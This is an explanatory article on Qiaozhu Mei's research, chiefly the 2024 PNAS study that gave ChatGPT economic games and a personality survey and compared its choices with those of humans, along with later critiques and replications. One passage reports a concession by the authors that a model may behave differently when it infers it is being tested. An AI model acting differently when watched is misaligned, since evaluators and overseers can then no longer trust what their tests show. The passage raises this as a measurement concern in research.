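# Qiaozhu Mei's work on behavioral Turing tests and bidirectional human-AI alignment

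## Who is Qiaozhu Mei, and how did he come to study the behavior of AI?

Qiaozhu Mei is a computer scientist at the University of Michigan. For most of his career he has built methods for learning about people from large records of what they write and do, such as search logs, blog posts, tweets, app installations, and small loans. More recently he has also studied the behavior of AI systems.

Two works from 2024 belong to that later period. In a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), Mei and three co-authors gave ChatGPT a personality survey and a set of economic games, and compared its answers with those of 108,314 people. The other work is a review of more than 400 papers on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the goals, preferences or values of the people they serve or affect. Its 24 authors argue that people also need help understanding, criticizing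 and adapting to AI. Mei led the PNAS study but was one of eight advisers on the review, so the review is much weaker evidence of his own views.

Mei earned his bachelor's degree at Peking University and his doctorate in computer science at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Leadership team* page, he is a professor of information and associate dean for research and innovation there, with a courtesy appointment in electrical engineering and computer science. He was the founding director of the school's master's program in applied data science, one of the university's first fully online degrees.

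### Text, and the people behind it

Mei finished his doctorate in December 2009 under ChengXiang Zhai, with a dissertation called *Contextual text mining* (2010). Text mining means getting useful patterns out of more documents than anyone could read, and one of its standard tools is the topic model, which sorts documents by subject without anyone labeling them first. A topic, in such a model, is a list of words with probabilities attached (a baseball topic would give "inning" a high one), and a document is a blend of topics. In symbols, the chance of meeting word w in document d is a sum over the topics k:

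p(w | d) = Σ p(w | k) · p(k | d)

Fitting the model means finding the probabilities on the right-hand side that best account for the words in the documents.

In this simple form the model leaves out things a human reader would use, such as who wrote the text, when, and whether the writer was pleased or annoyed. Mei's dissertation adds this information to the model. He sorts it into explicit context (time, place, author), implicit context (such as the feeling behind a product review) and complex context (such as the social network that connects the authors). He then builds a general topic model whose patterns can vary with any of these. A company could use it to see how the topics in favorable reviews differ from those in hostile ones, and a search engine could use it to tailor results to the person searching. He also worked on giving topics readable labels, since a list of probabilities is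 not much use to most people.

The dissertation was one of two additional finalists for that year's doctoral award in data mining, according to KDnuggets' *SIGKDD Outstanding Doctoral Dissertations* (2010). Mei kept working on topic models at Michigan. In 2014 he, Jian Tang and three colleagues won a best paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning for a mathematical analysis of what limits these models.

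A year later Tang, Mei and four others published LINE, a method for turning a large network into a form a computer can compare and search. It gives each member of the network a short list of numbers, called a vector, so that members who are close in the network have similar vectors. *Network Embedding* (2019), a survey of such methods, describes two measures of closeness. First-order proximity is the strength of the direct link between two members. Second-order proximity compares the strengths of their links to everyone in the network, and is high when these are similar. Two Facebook users who aren't friends but have forty friends in common would score zero on the first measure and high on the second. The textbook *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) explains that both are used because most pairs in a large network have no direct link.

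### From records of behavior to motives

The University of Michigan's *Selected Publications* list for Mei, which runs to 2017, shows his research moving from what people write toward what they choose, and then toward why they choose it. None of this work is about AI behavior yet.

In 2016, for example, he and several colleagues published "Voting with Their Feet", a paper on inferring what smartphone users like from how they manage their apps. Someone who installs an app and promptly deletes it probably didn't like it, even if they never write a review. Economists call this kind of reasoning revealed preference. They observe what someone chooses, then work out which goal would best predict those choices. The result is an as-if objective, meaning that it predicts the person's behavior but they may not actually have that goal in mind. The ChatGPT study relies heavily on this idea.

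Mei's earlier work that comes closest to his study of AI behavior, though, is a series of papers on microfinance that he wrote with Yan Chen and others. They study "pro-social" lending, in which people lend at least partly to help the borrower. The first paper, in 2012, examined lenders' motives. The second, published in the economics journal *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2015, examined whether competition between teams of lenders increases lending. The third, published in PNAS in 2016, found that recommending teams promotes lending. Eight years later, Mei published on ChatGPT's generosity in the same journal.

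Two smaller items look relevant in hindsight. The list for 2016 includes a report on a challenge to detect bots on Twitter, a practical version of telling machines from people, run by DARPA, the US defense research agency. In 2020, Samuel Carton, Mei and Paul Resnick studied software that flags toxic comments online and found that explaining its decisions by pointing to features of the text didn't help people catch its mistakes. That study already dealt with what a person needs in order to judge an AI system, which is the half of alignment that the 2024 review proposes adding.

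Mei's career was less planned than it can be made to look. His publication list also includes many papers on medical records, advertising and search, and very little of it points toward chatbots. His habit of working from large records of behavior does carry over to his study of AI. On his University of Michigan page, last updated in summer 2024, he still describes his research as models and techniques for large-scale "text, networks, and behavioral data".

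### Turing's game and the economists' games

In 1950, the British computing pioneer Alan Turing proposed a test to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and tries to tell which is which. The machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably tell them apart. Turing called this the imitation game, but most people now call it the Turing test.

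Large language models are awkward subjects for a conversational Turing test because they are trained largely to predict what text comes next, so it's no great surprise when they talk like people. Mei made this point in a February 2024 interview for the University of Michigan School of Information's *ChatGPT acts more altruistically, cooperatively than humans*. He wanted to look beyond what the models "say" to how they decide. The behavioral Turing test therefore checks whether someone could tell an AI's choices from those made by people.

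Such a test requires choices that are the same for everybody, and economic games provide them. An economic game is a short decision task with fixed payoffs. In the trust game, an investor starts with $100 and may pass any part of it to a second player, the banker, who receives three times that amount. The banker then decides how much to send back. If the investor passes $50, the banker receives $150 and might return $75. The investor then ends with $125 and the banker with $75, so both are better off than if the investor had kept everything. But the banker doesn't have to return anything. A purely selfish banker would keep the $150, and an investor who expected that would pass nothing. So the amount passed roughly measures trust, and the amount returned roughly measures fairness and reciprocity.

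Experimenters like these games because being generous costs players money, and the experimenter knows exactly how much. Asking people whether they are generous is less informative, since most will say yes. Every player follows the same rules, so experimenters can compare the choices of thousands of strangers on one scale. They can also give an AI system the same instructions and place its choices on that scale.

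Mei overstated the study's novelty when he told his interviewer that before it "there wasn't a way" to go beyond what chatbots say and understand how they make decisions. Gati Aher, Rosa Arriaga and Adam Kalai had already published a paper in 2023 on using language models to replicate experiments with human subjects, and Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz had given GPT-3 tests from cognitive psychology. Mei and his co-authors had a much stronger claim to novelty in the amount of data on human behavior they could compare with the machine's answers.

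### Who did what on the ChatGPT study

*A Turing Test* (2023) appeared as a preprint in December 2023, and PNAS published it the following February. Mei is the first author and shares the role of corresponding author with Matthew O. Jackson, a Stanford economist known for his work on game theory and on social and economic networks. The second and third authors are Yutong Xie, then Mei's doctoral student, and Walter Yuan of the company MobLab.

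News accounts have given Jackson slightly more of the credit. The Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Study finds ChatGPT's latest bot behaves like humans, only better* describes a team "anchored by" Jackson, though it also calls Mei the lead author. The paper probably needed both of them, since the games and revealed-preference analysis come from Jackson's discipline and the large-scale comparison of behavioral data comes from Mei's.

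It also needed MobLab. The company runs an online platform on which teachers have their students play economic games in class, and according to the AI Behavioral Science workshop page, thousands of educational institutions use it. Yuan is its chief executive and a co-founder, and before that he managed experimental laboratories at Caltech and UCLA. Years of classroom sessions leave behind a very large file of people's moves in standard games. MobLab supplied that file for the study, and few university laboratories could have collected anything like it on their own. (The personality scores came from a separate public database.)

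MobLab has stayed involved in the research since. In spring 2025, Jackson, Mei, Xie, Yuan and Stephanie Wang, an economist at the University of Pittsburgh and another co-founder of MobLab, organized a workshop on what they call AI behavioral science, which uses the methods of the social sciences to study AI behavior and human behavior around AI. MobLab and CASBS, a Stanford center for the behavioral sciences, paid for the workshop, which led to a long joint paper, *AI Behavioral Science* (2025). *AI Behavioral Science* discloses the funding and declares no competing interest, but two of the five workshop organizers co-founded MobLab, whose product is economic games.

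### His part in the alignment review

People worried about alignment long before chatbots. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if we hand our aims to a machine we can't easily interrupt, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The difficulty is partly technical, since a designer has to state a goal precisely enough to train a system on it. Alignment is also difficult because what people order, what they mean, what their behavior suggests they prefer and what is good for them can all differ. Mei's work on apps bears on the preferences that behavior suggests. Someone who opens a gambling app every night has revealed a preference, but an AI system that served it might harm that person.

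In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) call their framework bidirectional because it covers both fitting AI to humans and helping humans adjust to AI. The paper is unusually explicit about each contributor's role. Hua Shen, then at Michigan, led the project. Tiffany Knearem of Google and Reshmi Ghosh of Microsoft led teams, and ten researchers, including Xie, worked under them. Mei is one of eight advisers, who are listed alphabetically and credited equally. Three "project leading advisors" rank above them: Paul Resnick and David Jurgens of Michigan, and Meredith Ringel Morris of Google DeepMind.

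As an adviser who signed the paper, Mei presumably agrees with its main points. The review fits his interests, and Resnick had been writing papers with him since at least 2011. But the list of roles gives no indication that the framework was Mei's idea, and if it belongs to any one person, it is Shen's.

### What he has said about risk and regulation

Little of the available material comes from Mei alone. He didn't discuss regulation in the 2024 interview, but he sounded hopeful, calling the ChatGPT results "more optimistic than concerning". He wanted future models, though, to represent the range of human preferences instead of a single average person, and he hoped the study would open a new field.

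The joint paper, on which Mei is one of five co-first authors, goes much further. In a draft dated November 2026, he and his coauthors write of "doomsday scenarios that one cannot ignore" and of swarms of AI agents coordinating in ways nobody anticipated. They want tests of AI behavior that developers, regulators and the public can all use, ideally before a system goes into service. They make a standard economic case for oversight, arguing that the companies that build AI have aims other than the general welfare and that some of the costs fall on people who have no part in the transaction. The remedies they mention include limits on how people use AI and restrictions on training data and algorithms, which they expect to be harder to regulate. They add that the AI industry may require government intervention on an international scale.

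Most of this is hedged with "could" or "may", and it is far from a legislative program. It also doesn't show that Mei has changed his mind since 2024, because the draft has many authors, from sixteen institutions, and AI agents in late 2026 can do things that the chatbots of 2023 could not. As a co-first author, Mei is more directly responsible for the joint paper than for the alignment review, but it is not known which of its sentences he wrote.

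## How did the 2024 study compare chatbots with people, and what did it find?

In *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked, for each role in their economic games, whether a chatbot's move or a person's move was more typical of people. ChatGPT-3 did worse on this test than a randomly chosen person. ChatGPT-4 did better, even though it was also much more generous than most people.

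### The games and the players

The two main subjects were versions of ChatGPT from March 2023 that programmers could query directly. Mei and colleagues call GPT-3.5-Turbo "ChatGPT-3" and GPT-4 "ChatGPT-4". Both are long out of date, and Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) have since tried economic games on five families of chatbots. The original study used six games:

- In the dictator game, one player divides $100 with another, who has no say in the matter.
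- In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of $100. If the responder turns it down, neither gets anything. The responder's move is the smallest offer they would accept.
- The trust game, described earlier, has an investor with $100 and a banker who receives triple whatever the investor passes on.
- In the bomb risk game, a player chooses how many of 100 boxes to open. Each box earns a point, but one of them hides a bomb that wipes out the score. Opening k boxes earns k × (100 − k)/100 points on average, which peaks at 25 points for 50 boxes.
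- In the public goods game, four players have $20 each and can put any of it in a common pot. Everyone then receives half of the pot's total, so each dollar costs the giver 50 cents and brings the other three 50 cents apiece.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, for five rounds. They get $400 each if both cooperate and $300 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $700 and the other player nothing.

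The ultimatum and trust games have two roles each, so the six games have eight roles in all. Each chatbot normally played each role in 30 separate sessions, but there were 80 sessions for bomb risk and 90 for the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers described each game to the chatbot and asked for its move. They had no way to pay it, so it gave up no real money by being generous.

The human players were 88,595 users of MobLab's classroom platform between 2015 and 2023. They came from 59 countries, but about 57% of the sessions took place in the United States and most of the players were college or high school students, which Mei and colleagues list as a limitation. The personality scores came from 19,719 people who had taken an online Big Five survey, which measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

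### How a move scores

To score a chatbot, Mei and colleagues drew one of its moves and one human move from the same role at random. The move that was more common among people won, and equally common moves tied. They repeated this with thousands of draws, and also matched people against people as a benchmark.

Suppose that 50% of people choose option A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C. A bot that always chooses A wins when the person chooses B or C, which is half the time, and ties the other half, so it never loses. Two randomly chosen people tie with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, and each wins 31% of the time. A bot that reproduced the human mix exactly would get the same results as a person, so it would do worse than the bot that always chooses A. A high score therefore indicates typical choices, and a bot can get one without any of the variety found among people.

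Mei and colleagues note in a footnote that if the judge also knew the bot's habits, a bot that always made the most common human move would always lose. In the example, the bot picks A every time and people pick it half the time. A judge who began with even odds and saw a single A should then think it two-thirds likely to be the bot's. The researchers considered a test with such a judge less faithful to Turing's, in which the interrogator doesn't study the machine beforehand.

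### Who won

In the January 2024 version of the paper, ChatGPT-4 won 45.2% of the comparisons on average, tied 23.5% and lost 31.3%. People matched against other people won 39.5%, tied 21.1% and lost 39.5%. ChatGPT-3 won 30.0%, tied 24.7% and lost 45.3%. By this measure ChatGPT-4 passed and ChatGPT-3 failed, but ChatGPT-4's results varied a lot from role to role.

| Role | ChatGPT-4 won | Tied | ChatGPT-4 lost | Person won against another person |
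|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 45.6% | 20.6% | 33.9% | 39.7% |
| Ultimatum proposer | 66.1% | 33.9% | 0% | 39.6% |
| Ultimatum responder | 38.8% | 18.6% | 42.6% | 41.3% |
| Trust investor | 24.8% | 10.0% | 65.2% | 42.4% |
| Trust banker | 53.0% | 18.6% | 28.4% | 41.3% |
| Public goods | 63.4% | 20.6% | 15.9% | 42.9% |
| Bomb risk | 66.0% | 18.5% | 15.5% | 43.7% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3.8% | 45.9% | 50.3% | 24.8% |

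As the proposer in the ultimatum game, ChatGPT-4 behaved like the A-only bot. It offered $50 in every session, which is the most common human offer, so it couldn't lose the comparison with human players.

ChatGPT-4's failure as the trust-game investor is more surprising, because on average it invested about as much as people do. The two players' combined payoff is $100 plus twice the investment, so the payoffs that Mei and colleagues report imply an average investment of about $46 for ChatGPT-4 and $44 for people. But ChatGPT-4 usually invested $50 and apparently never more, while people tended to invest either very little or nearly everything, so an amount close to their average could be an unusual choice.

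In the prisoner's dilemma, ChatGPT-4 cooperated in the first round in 91.7% of sessions, compared with 45.1% for people. (The appendix also gives a figure of 29 sessions out of 30.) Because most people defect, a cooperative move loses whenever it is compared with a human defection, which gives the 50.3% loss rate in the table (0.917 × 0.549). A bot that always defected would never have lost a draw. Against human partners, ChatGPT-4's first-round play would also have earned less money, about $205 on average compared with $345 for a typical human player.

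The chatbot didn't cooperate unconditionally, though. When its partner defected in the first round, it switched to defection in the second in every session that it had begun by cooperating. Economists call this tit for tat. But by the third round it was cooperating again in 25 of 30 sessions, even though its partner had kept defecting.

In the bomb risk game, both chatbots most often opened 50 boxes, the number with the highest average payoff. Mei and colleagues describe ChatGPT-4 as neutral toward risk, but in 13.8% of its sessions it opened 99 boxes, a choice that earns less than one point on average and is hard to reconcile with risk neutrality. ChatGPT-3 looked more cautious. It opened about 40 boxes on average in the first round, 26 after one explosion and 15 after two in a row, although earlier explosions don't affect where the next bomb is.

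### Indistinguishable, but different

ChatGPT-4 gave away exactly half the money in every session of the dictator game, while people gave an average of about $26. When it played a banker whose $50 investment from another player had grown to $150, it sent back about $89 on average, compared with $59 for people. ChatGPT-3 sent back more, $112.50, but gave only about $35 as dictator.

In their abstract, Mei and colleagues call ChatGPT-4's behavior and personality "statistically indistinguishable from a random human". They also write there that the chatbots' behavior often differs from what people do on average or most commonly. These claims are compatible because the first is about individual moves and the second is about the overall pattern.

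In the dictator game, about a fifth of people give exactly $50, as ChatGPT-4 did every time, so a single $50 gift is no reason to suspect a machine. But the chance that 30 randomly chosen people would all give $50 is less than one in a hundred million trillion. A judge who saw all of ChatGPT-4's answers together could easily tell them from those of 30 random people.

That comparison is a little unfair to the chatbot, as Mei and colleagues recognize. The human spread comes from thousands of different people, while the chatbot's comes from asking one system the same question repeatedly. A single person might also give $50 thirty times. But unlike a single person, a chatbot can make decisions with huge numbers of others, so Mei and colleagues worry about a loss of diversity in personalities and strategies. In his interview with the University of Michigan School of Information, Mei called the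 chatbot's preferences "much narrower than the human distribution" and said this matters in areas such as product design, policymaking and education.

"Indistinguishable" is also a slightly odd word for the score. Strictly speaking, the test did distinguish ChatGPT-4 from people, because ChatGPT-4 was too typical and won or tied significantly more often than a random person did.

### Generous but not especially agreeable

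The survey has 50 statements, ten for each trait, such as "I am the life of the party". The chatbots rated how well each one described them on a five-point scale. Mei and colleagues didn't use the draw-and-compare rule here. They reported the percentage of human respondents who scored lower than each chatbot:

| Trait | ChatGPT-4 | ChatGPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 37.9% | 5.0% |
| Conscientiousness | 62.7% | 47.1% |
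| Extraversion | 53.4% | 49.4% |
| Agreeableness | 32.4% | 17.2% |
| Neuroticism | 41.3% | 45.4% |

ChatGPT-4 scored close to the middle on all five traits, and ChatGPT-3 was far from it only on openness. ChatGPT-3 failed to give a valid answer to nearly 30% of the conscientiousness questions, and the researchers repeated each question until they had 30 valid responses.

The low agreeableness scores seem at odds with the generosity in the games. Jackson's explanation, in the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences account, is that someone can be agreeable without being cooperative, like an official who turns you down very politely. He thinks the chatbot is cooperative but less agreeable. It helps, but "it might not do it with as much of a smile." That's plausible, though the survey records how a chatbot describes itself, and the study didn't measure its manner with other players.

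### What goal would predict these choices?

OpenAI trained these models to predict text and then to give answers that human raters preferred. Neither step sets a goal for dividing $100 with a stranger. Mei and colleagues therefore worked backward from the choices to an as-if objective. They began with a weighted average of the two players' payoffs:

b × own payoff + (1 − b) × partner's payoff

A purely selfish player has b = 1 and a purely selfless one has b = 0. At b = 0.5, the player weighs both payoffs equally and so tries to maximize their total.

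To find the best b, the researchers took each possible value in turn and calculated the highest score a player could expect against human partners. They then measured how far each actual choice fell short of it:

error = (1 − score of the choice / best possible score)²

For instance, a selfish dictator would keep all $100. ChatGPT-4 kept $50, half of the best possible score, so its error at b = 1 is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. Averaged over the games, the error was smallest at b = 0.5 for both chatbots and at b = 0.6 for people.

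The gap between b = 0.5 and b = 0.6 makes little difference to how well the formula fits. The average human error is 0.05 at b = 0.5 and 0.04 at b = 0.6, and ChatGPT-4's is 0.03 at both. The formula fits ChatGPT-4 better than it fits people, who vary more and are harder to predict with any single b.

There is a bigger problem with the formula. Suppose a dictator gives away x dollars. At b = 0.5 the score is

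0.5 × (100 − x) + 0.5 × x = 50

whatever x is. Keeping everything, splitting equally and giving everything away all score 50, so the formula can't explain why ChatGPT-4 always chose the equal split. The same thing happens with the banker, who divides a fixed sum, and in the public goods game, where the giver's loss exactly equals each other player's gain. In these three roles, out of the seven that went into the estimate, b = 0.5 fits every possible choice perfectly, whether a person or a chatbot made it. That pulls the average toward 0.5 for everyone.

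Mei and colleagues note that the formula is indifferent to how a total is divided at b = 0.5, and they also try one that isn't:

(b × √own payoff + (1 − b) × √partner's payoff)²

Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution function. Because of the square roots, a player's first few dollars count for more than later ones, which favors sharing. At b = 0.5, an equal split of $100 scores (0.5 × √50 + 0.5 × √50)² = 50, while keeping everything scores (0.5 × √100)² = 25. In the dictator game, this version does separate people from ChatGPT-4. People's choices fit best at about b = 0.7, while ChatGPT-4's fit almost perfectly anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. This is better evidence than the simpler formula's headline result that ChatGPT-4 acts as if it weighs both players equally.

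The ultimatum game is the exception, with a best fit of b = 1 for both people and chatbots. An equal offer can earn a proposer more because human responders reject many low offers. ChatGPT-4 always offered $50, which would have earned it about $46 on average, compared with $34 for human proposers. A selfish player who understood people well might also offer half.

### How much the wording mattered

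An as-if objective helps predict what a chatbot will do next only if the chatbot's behavior is fairly stable. Mei and colleagues found that small changes in wording could shift that behavior, at least for some roles and models. When they asked ChatGPT-3 to explain its choice as dictator, its average gift rose from about $35 to $46. It rose to about $42 when they suggested a witness by adding a sentence in which a "game host" hands over the money. ChatGPT-4 still gave $50 in both cases. In the dictator game, then, only ChatGPT-3 became more generous when it had to explain itself, although the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences reports that "the bots" did.

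ChatGPT-4 was less consistent as the responder in the ultimatum game. Under the standard instructions, its answers clustered at $1 and $50. A responder who cares only about money should accept $1 rather than get nothing, while $50 is the fair share. When the researchers told ChatGPT-4 that it was a mathematician and listed a mathematician's duties, it mostly asked for $1. As a legislator, it asked for $50 in most sessions, although the appendix reports that the shift in the median for that role wasn't statistically significant. Mentioning the proposer's gender also raised the amount ChatGPT-4 asked for, with no clear difference between genders.

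Playing one role in a game changed how the chatbots played the other. Both invested more if they had already played the banker, and returned more if they had already played the investor. After playing the proposer in the ultimatum game, ChatGPT-4 demanded less as responder, with a median demand of $15. Mei and colleagues write that the chatbots behave "as if" they were learning. The qualification matters because both turns took place in the same chat, so the first question and answer were in the model's input when it answered the second.

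The authors call this part of their work "far from systematic", and they didn't run matching experiments to see whether the same wording affects people as much. Jackson said in the Stanford account that it wasn't clear how stable the behaviors would be or how the bots would act in other situations.

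## Does behaving like a human in these games show what the authors say it shows?

The games only partly support the paper's claims. They are decent evidence that the ChatGPT-4 of 2023 shared money more evenly than most people when someone described a simple game to it. They are much weaker evidence that such a system would make a good negotiator or caregiver.

Mei and colleagues wrote that the chatbots' altruism and cooperation "may make AI well-suited" for negotiation, dispute resolution or caregiving. Mei told the University of Michigan School of Information in an interview that the results "should increase people's trust in AI in certain tasks", and gave the same three examples.

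### How people received the study

Coverage of the paper repeated its suggestion about jobs more than its qualifications. Scimex's *Is ChatGPT a better person than you* repeated the list of jobs and added customer service, which the paper also mentions. Losey (2024), in *New Study Shows AIs are Genuinely Nicer than Most People*, hoped the research would begin to counter "widespread fear-mongering" about AI. Jackson was more careful, saying in the Santa Fe Institute's *A test of AI personalities and behavior* that people need to learn early where to expect great things from AI and where to expect bad ones. The paper ends with a warning that its results illustrate a way of testing AI and don't broadly represent how AI behaves.

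Less than two weeks after the study appeared, PNAS published a commentary on it by Juanjuan Meng of Peking University, *AI emerges as the frontier in behavioral science* (2024). Meng treated the study mainly as the start of a new research direction. She called for a comprehensive way to assess AI behavior and for deliberately engineering it, and raised possible harms to people, such as algorithmic bias and cognitive decline. The commentary was friendly, and Meng later co-authored *AI Behavioral Science*, the joint paper from the spring 2025 workshop.

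The stronger criticism came from elsewhere. Some of it is about using chatbots as stand-ins for human subjects, which the 2024 study didn't propose. But most of it also bears on whether the games reveal a stable tendency.

### Had ChatGPT already read about the games?

Economists have written about the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma for decades, so training data drawn from a large share of the internet almost certainly covers both. Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) therefore chose a more obscure game for *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*.

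Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and each receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Asking for 20 is safe, but a player who expects the other to do that does best to ask for 19 and collect 39. A player who expects 19 does best to ask for 18 and collect 38, and so on down. How far a player's number falls below 20 shows roughly how many steps ahead they are thinking. In the original experiment, with 108 people, the typical choice was 17, or three steps.

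Gao and colleagues ran 1,000 separate sessions with each of eight models in early 2024. Nearly all the advanced models picked 19 or 20. GPT-3.5 was the exception, and its answers were more spread out than people's. When the researchers changed the rules in a way that leads more people to pick 19, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus answered exactly as before.

They then asked each model 100 times to recite the rules of the shekel game. They did the same for the beauty contest, a much better-known game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. It tests the same kind of reasoning, and earlier studies had found that models playing it reason about as deeply as people, or more deeply. The models recited the beauty contest's rules correctly 75–100% of the time and the shekel game's rules almost never.

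This is a good reason to be suspicious of results from famous games, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT-4's choices came from its training data. Gao and colleagues compared recall for only two games, which differ in more than fame, and neither is in the 2024 study. Copying published human results would also have made ChatGPT-4 less generous and less cooperative than it was. If the training data did shape its play, ChatGPT-4 more likely picked up the idea that an even split is fair.

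Training on human feedback is another possible explanation. Gao and colleagues think it pushes models toward fairness, and Claude 3 Opus's stated reason for its high requests in the shekel game was to let its opponent gain more. But models' stated reasons are weak evidence. GPT-4's stated reason for choosing 19 was a dislike of losses, yet it made the same choice in a version that held the loss fixed.

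Mei and his co-authors concede in *AI Behavioral Science* that a leading model may have learned the classic games and the answers researchers expect, and that it may behave differently when it infers that it is being tested. Their discussion of measurement offers no specific remedy for either problem. For the first, Gao and colleagues suggest asking the model for the instructions before the experiment and comparing familiar games with unfamiliar ones. The 2024 study could easily have included these checks.

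### The same game in different words

In Mei's 2024 study, ChatGPT-4 cooperated far more often than people in the prisoner's dilemma, but *Homo-Silicus* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2024) found that GPT-4 cooperated significantly less often than people.

They were replicating an experiment with 162 Japanese students. Each player has 100, 200 or 400 yen and can keep it or give it to the partner, who receives double. Judged by the payoffs alone, cooperation is more worthwhile in this game than in the 2024 study's version. Giving up 100 yen here raises the partner's payoff by 200 yen, whereas a player who cooperates in the 2024 version gives up $300 and raises the partner's payoff by $400, whatever the partner does.

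The two experiments differ in several other ways. Polachek and colleagues used single rounds without feedback instead of five rounds in a row, and their prompts reflected that the original players were students. The models may also have been different versions of GPT-4. Nobody knows which of these differences mattered, which makes it harder to rely on the first result. The order of the questions also had an effect. Each model Polachek and colleagues tested cooperated most in the first game it was given and least in the third, regardless of the amount of money.

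Gao and colleagues found that the language of the instructions also affected GPT-4's play in the shekel game. Its choices showed fewer steps of thinking ahead when the instructions were in Chinese than when they were in English.

In *AI Behavioral Science*, Mei and his co-authors accept much of this criticism. They say researchers should publish a sensitivity profile with every result, showing how much the result changes across many paraphrases and formats, and should compare models on those profiles instead of on one prompt. Because a model's answers vary between runs, they also want researchers to report at least the full distribution of answers, the number of runs and the randomness setting. The 2024 study did well on distributions but tried only a handful of variations in wording.

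They add that one system may have several behavioral profiles, so the as-if objective that researchers recover may describe only one of them. Mei's later research supports this. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Can AI explain human behavior* describes a paper in which he and his colleagues varied the prompts to a language model and got "the full range of human behaviors" in classic economic games, which they use to study human motives. Someone who deploys a chatbot could therefore probably make it stingy with a few sentences, so its generosity looks like a default setting they can change.

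### Nobody paid the chatbot

ChatGPT-4 was playing for imaginary money, so "altruistic" is a generous description of what it did.

This objection is strong against any claim about the chatbot's character, but weaker against a prediction of how it will act at work, where nobody will pay it either. For predicting its behavior at work, it is more useful to know whether it responds sensibly to larger sums and to the risk of refusal.

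Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested this on ten models in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*. They borrowed their design from an experiment in Indian villages, where the largest sum, 20,000 rupees, was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. Human proposers in the ultimatum game offered smaller shares as the stakes rose. With imaginary money, only one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did so consistently, and its offers were far lower than people's. Most models also offered less when told they already had 493 rupees, which had not significantly changed people's offers.

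Only five of the ten models offered more in the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse, than in the dictator game, where they can't. GPT-4 offered less in the ultimatum game. That is a bad sign for a negotiator, since much of negotiation is working out what the other side will refuse.

### One chatbot and a whole population

One chatbot's answers vary less than a population's, and how much this matters depends on the use. Consistency is useful when two roommates want a chatbot to split a bill. It is more of a problem for a company that asks a chatbot what its customers want, because the answers may understate how much those customers differ.

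Xie, Liu and colleagues (2024) therefore added a second measure to the original test in *How Different AI Chatbots Behave*. The team includes Mei and all three of his co-authors from the first study. They gave the same six games to five families of chatbots, with 50 responses per game, and calculated the Wasserstein distance between each chatbot's answers and people's. This is the average distance one set of answers would have to move to match the other. If half of all people give $0 and half give $50, while a bot always gives $50, half the bot's answers would have to move by $50, so the distance is $25.

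| Player | Won | Tied | Lost | Cooperated first in prisoner's dilemma | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% | 29.5% | 24.1% | 100% | 22.28 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 41.6% | 22.4% | 36.0% | 100% | 20.46 |
| GPT-4o | 40.6% | 22.2% | 37.2% | 94% | 24.02 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.3% | 20.2% | 43.5% | 100% | 20.69 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 29.9% | 17.2% | 52.9% | 60% | 22.24 |
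| People | 39.5% | 21.0% | 39.5% | 45% | 0 |

Llama did best on the original test and Gemini did worst, yet they are almost equally far from the human distribution. Of all 17 model versions, a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5-Turbo came closest to the human distribution, because its answers were more varied. That version is closely related to the ChatGPT-3 that failed the first study's test.

Xie and colleagues' results don't support their claim that all the chatbots showed a "remarkable ability to pass the Turing test". Gemini won about as often as ChatGPT-3 had and lost more often, and the first study counted ChatGPT-3 as a failure. Claude also lost more often than it won.

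### Do newer models behave the same way?

The finding that chatbots are generous has held up fairly well, though not for every model. All five chatbots in the table cooperated more than people in the prisoner's dilemma, and as a group they gave more than people in the dictator game. In the 2026 experiment by Polachek and colleagues, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 offered larger average shares than people in the ultimatum game. But DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, gave almost nothing as dictator. As proposer in the ultimatum game, it reasoned explicitly about how little it could offer without being rejected.

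Other traits have changed more. In the bomb risk game, ChatGPT-4 usually opened 50 boxes. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4o, released a year later, opened about 14 on average. That earns about 12 points on average, less than half of what 50 boxes earn. Gemini 1.5 Pro often split the money evenly as dictator but offered $90 or more as ultimatum proposer, far more than it needed to avoid rejection.

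In *AI Behavioral Science*, Mei and his co-authors call findings about commercial models "dated observations of a moving target". They want researchers to pin the model version, publish it with the date and full prompts, and rerun the same tests over time. They also recommend repeating results on open-weight models, whose files anyone can keep and inspect. The five-family comparison mostly follows this advice, but it identifies its Gemini model as "gemini-1.5-pro-latest", a label that can point to different versions at different times.

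*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the group's most recent large test, covers 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and 12 tasks. The leading general-purpose models' answers varied less than people's, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) 0.53 to 0.70 times as large. If people's gifts had a standard deviation of $30, the models' would be about $16 to $21. The researchers also resampled the human answers to find how large a distance chance alone would produce. On average, even the best model on each task was 4.6 times that far from people. On the task closest to the 2024 games, where models must give the spread of people's first moves, the best model was about eight times that far.

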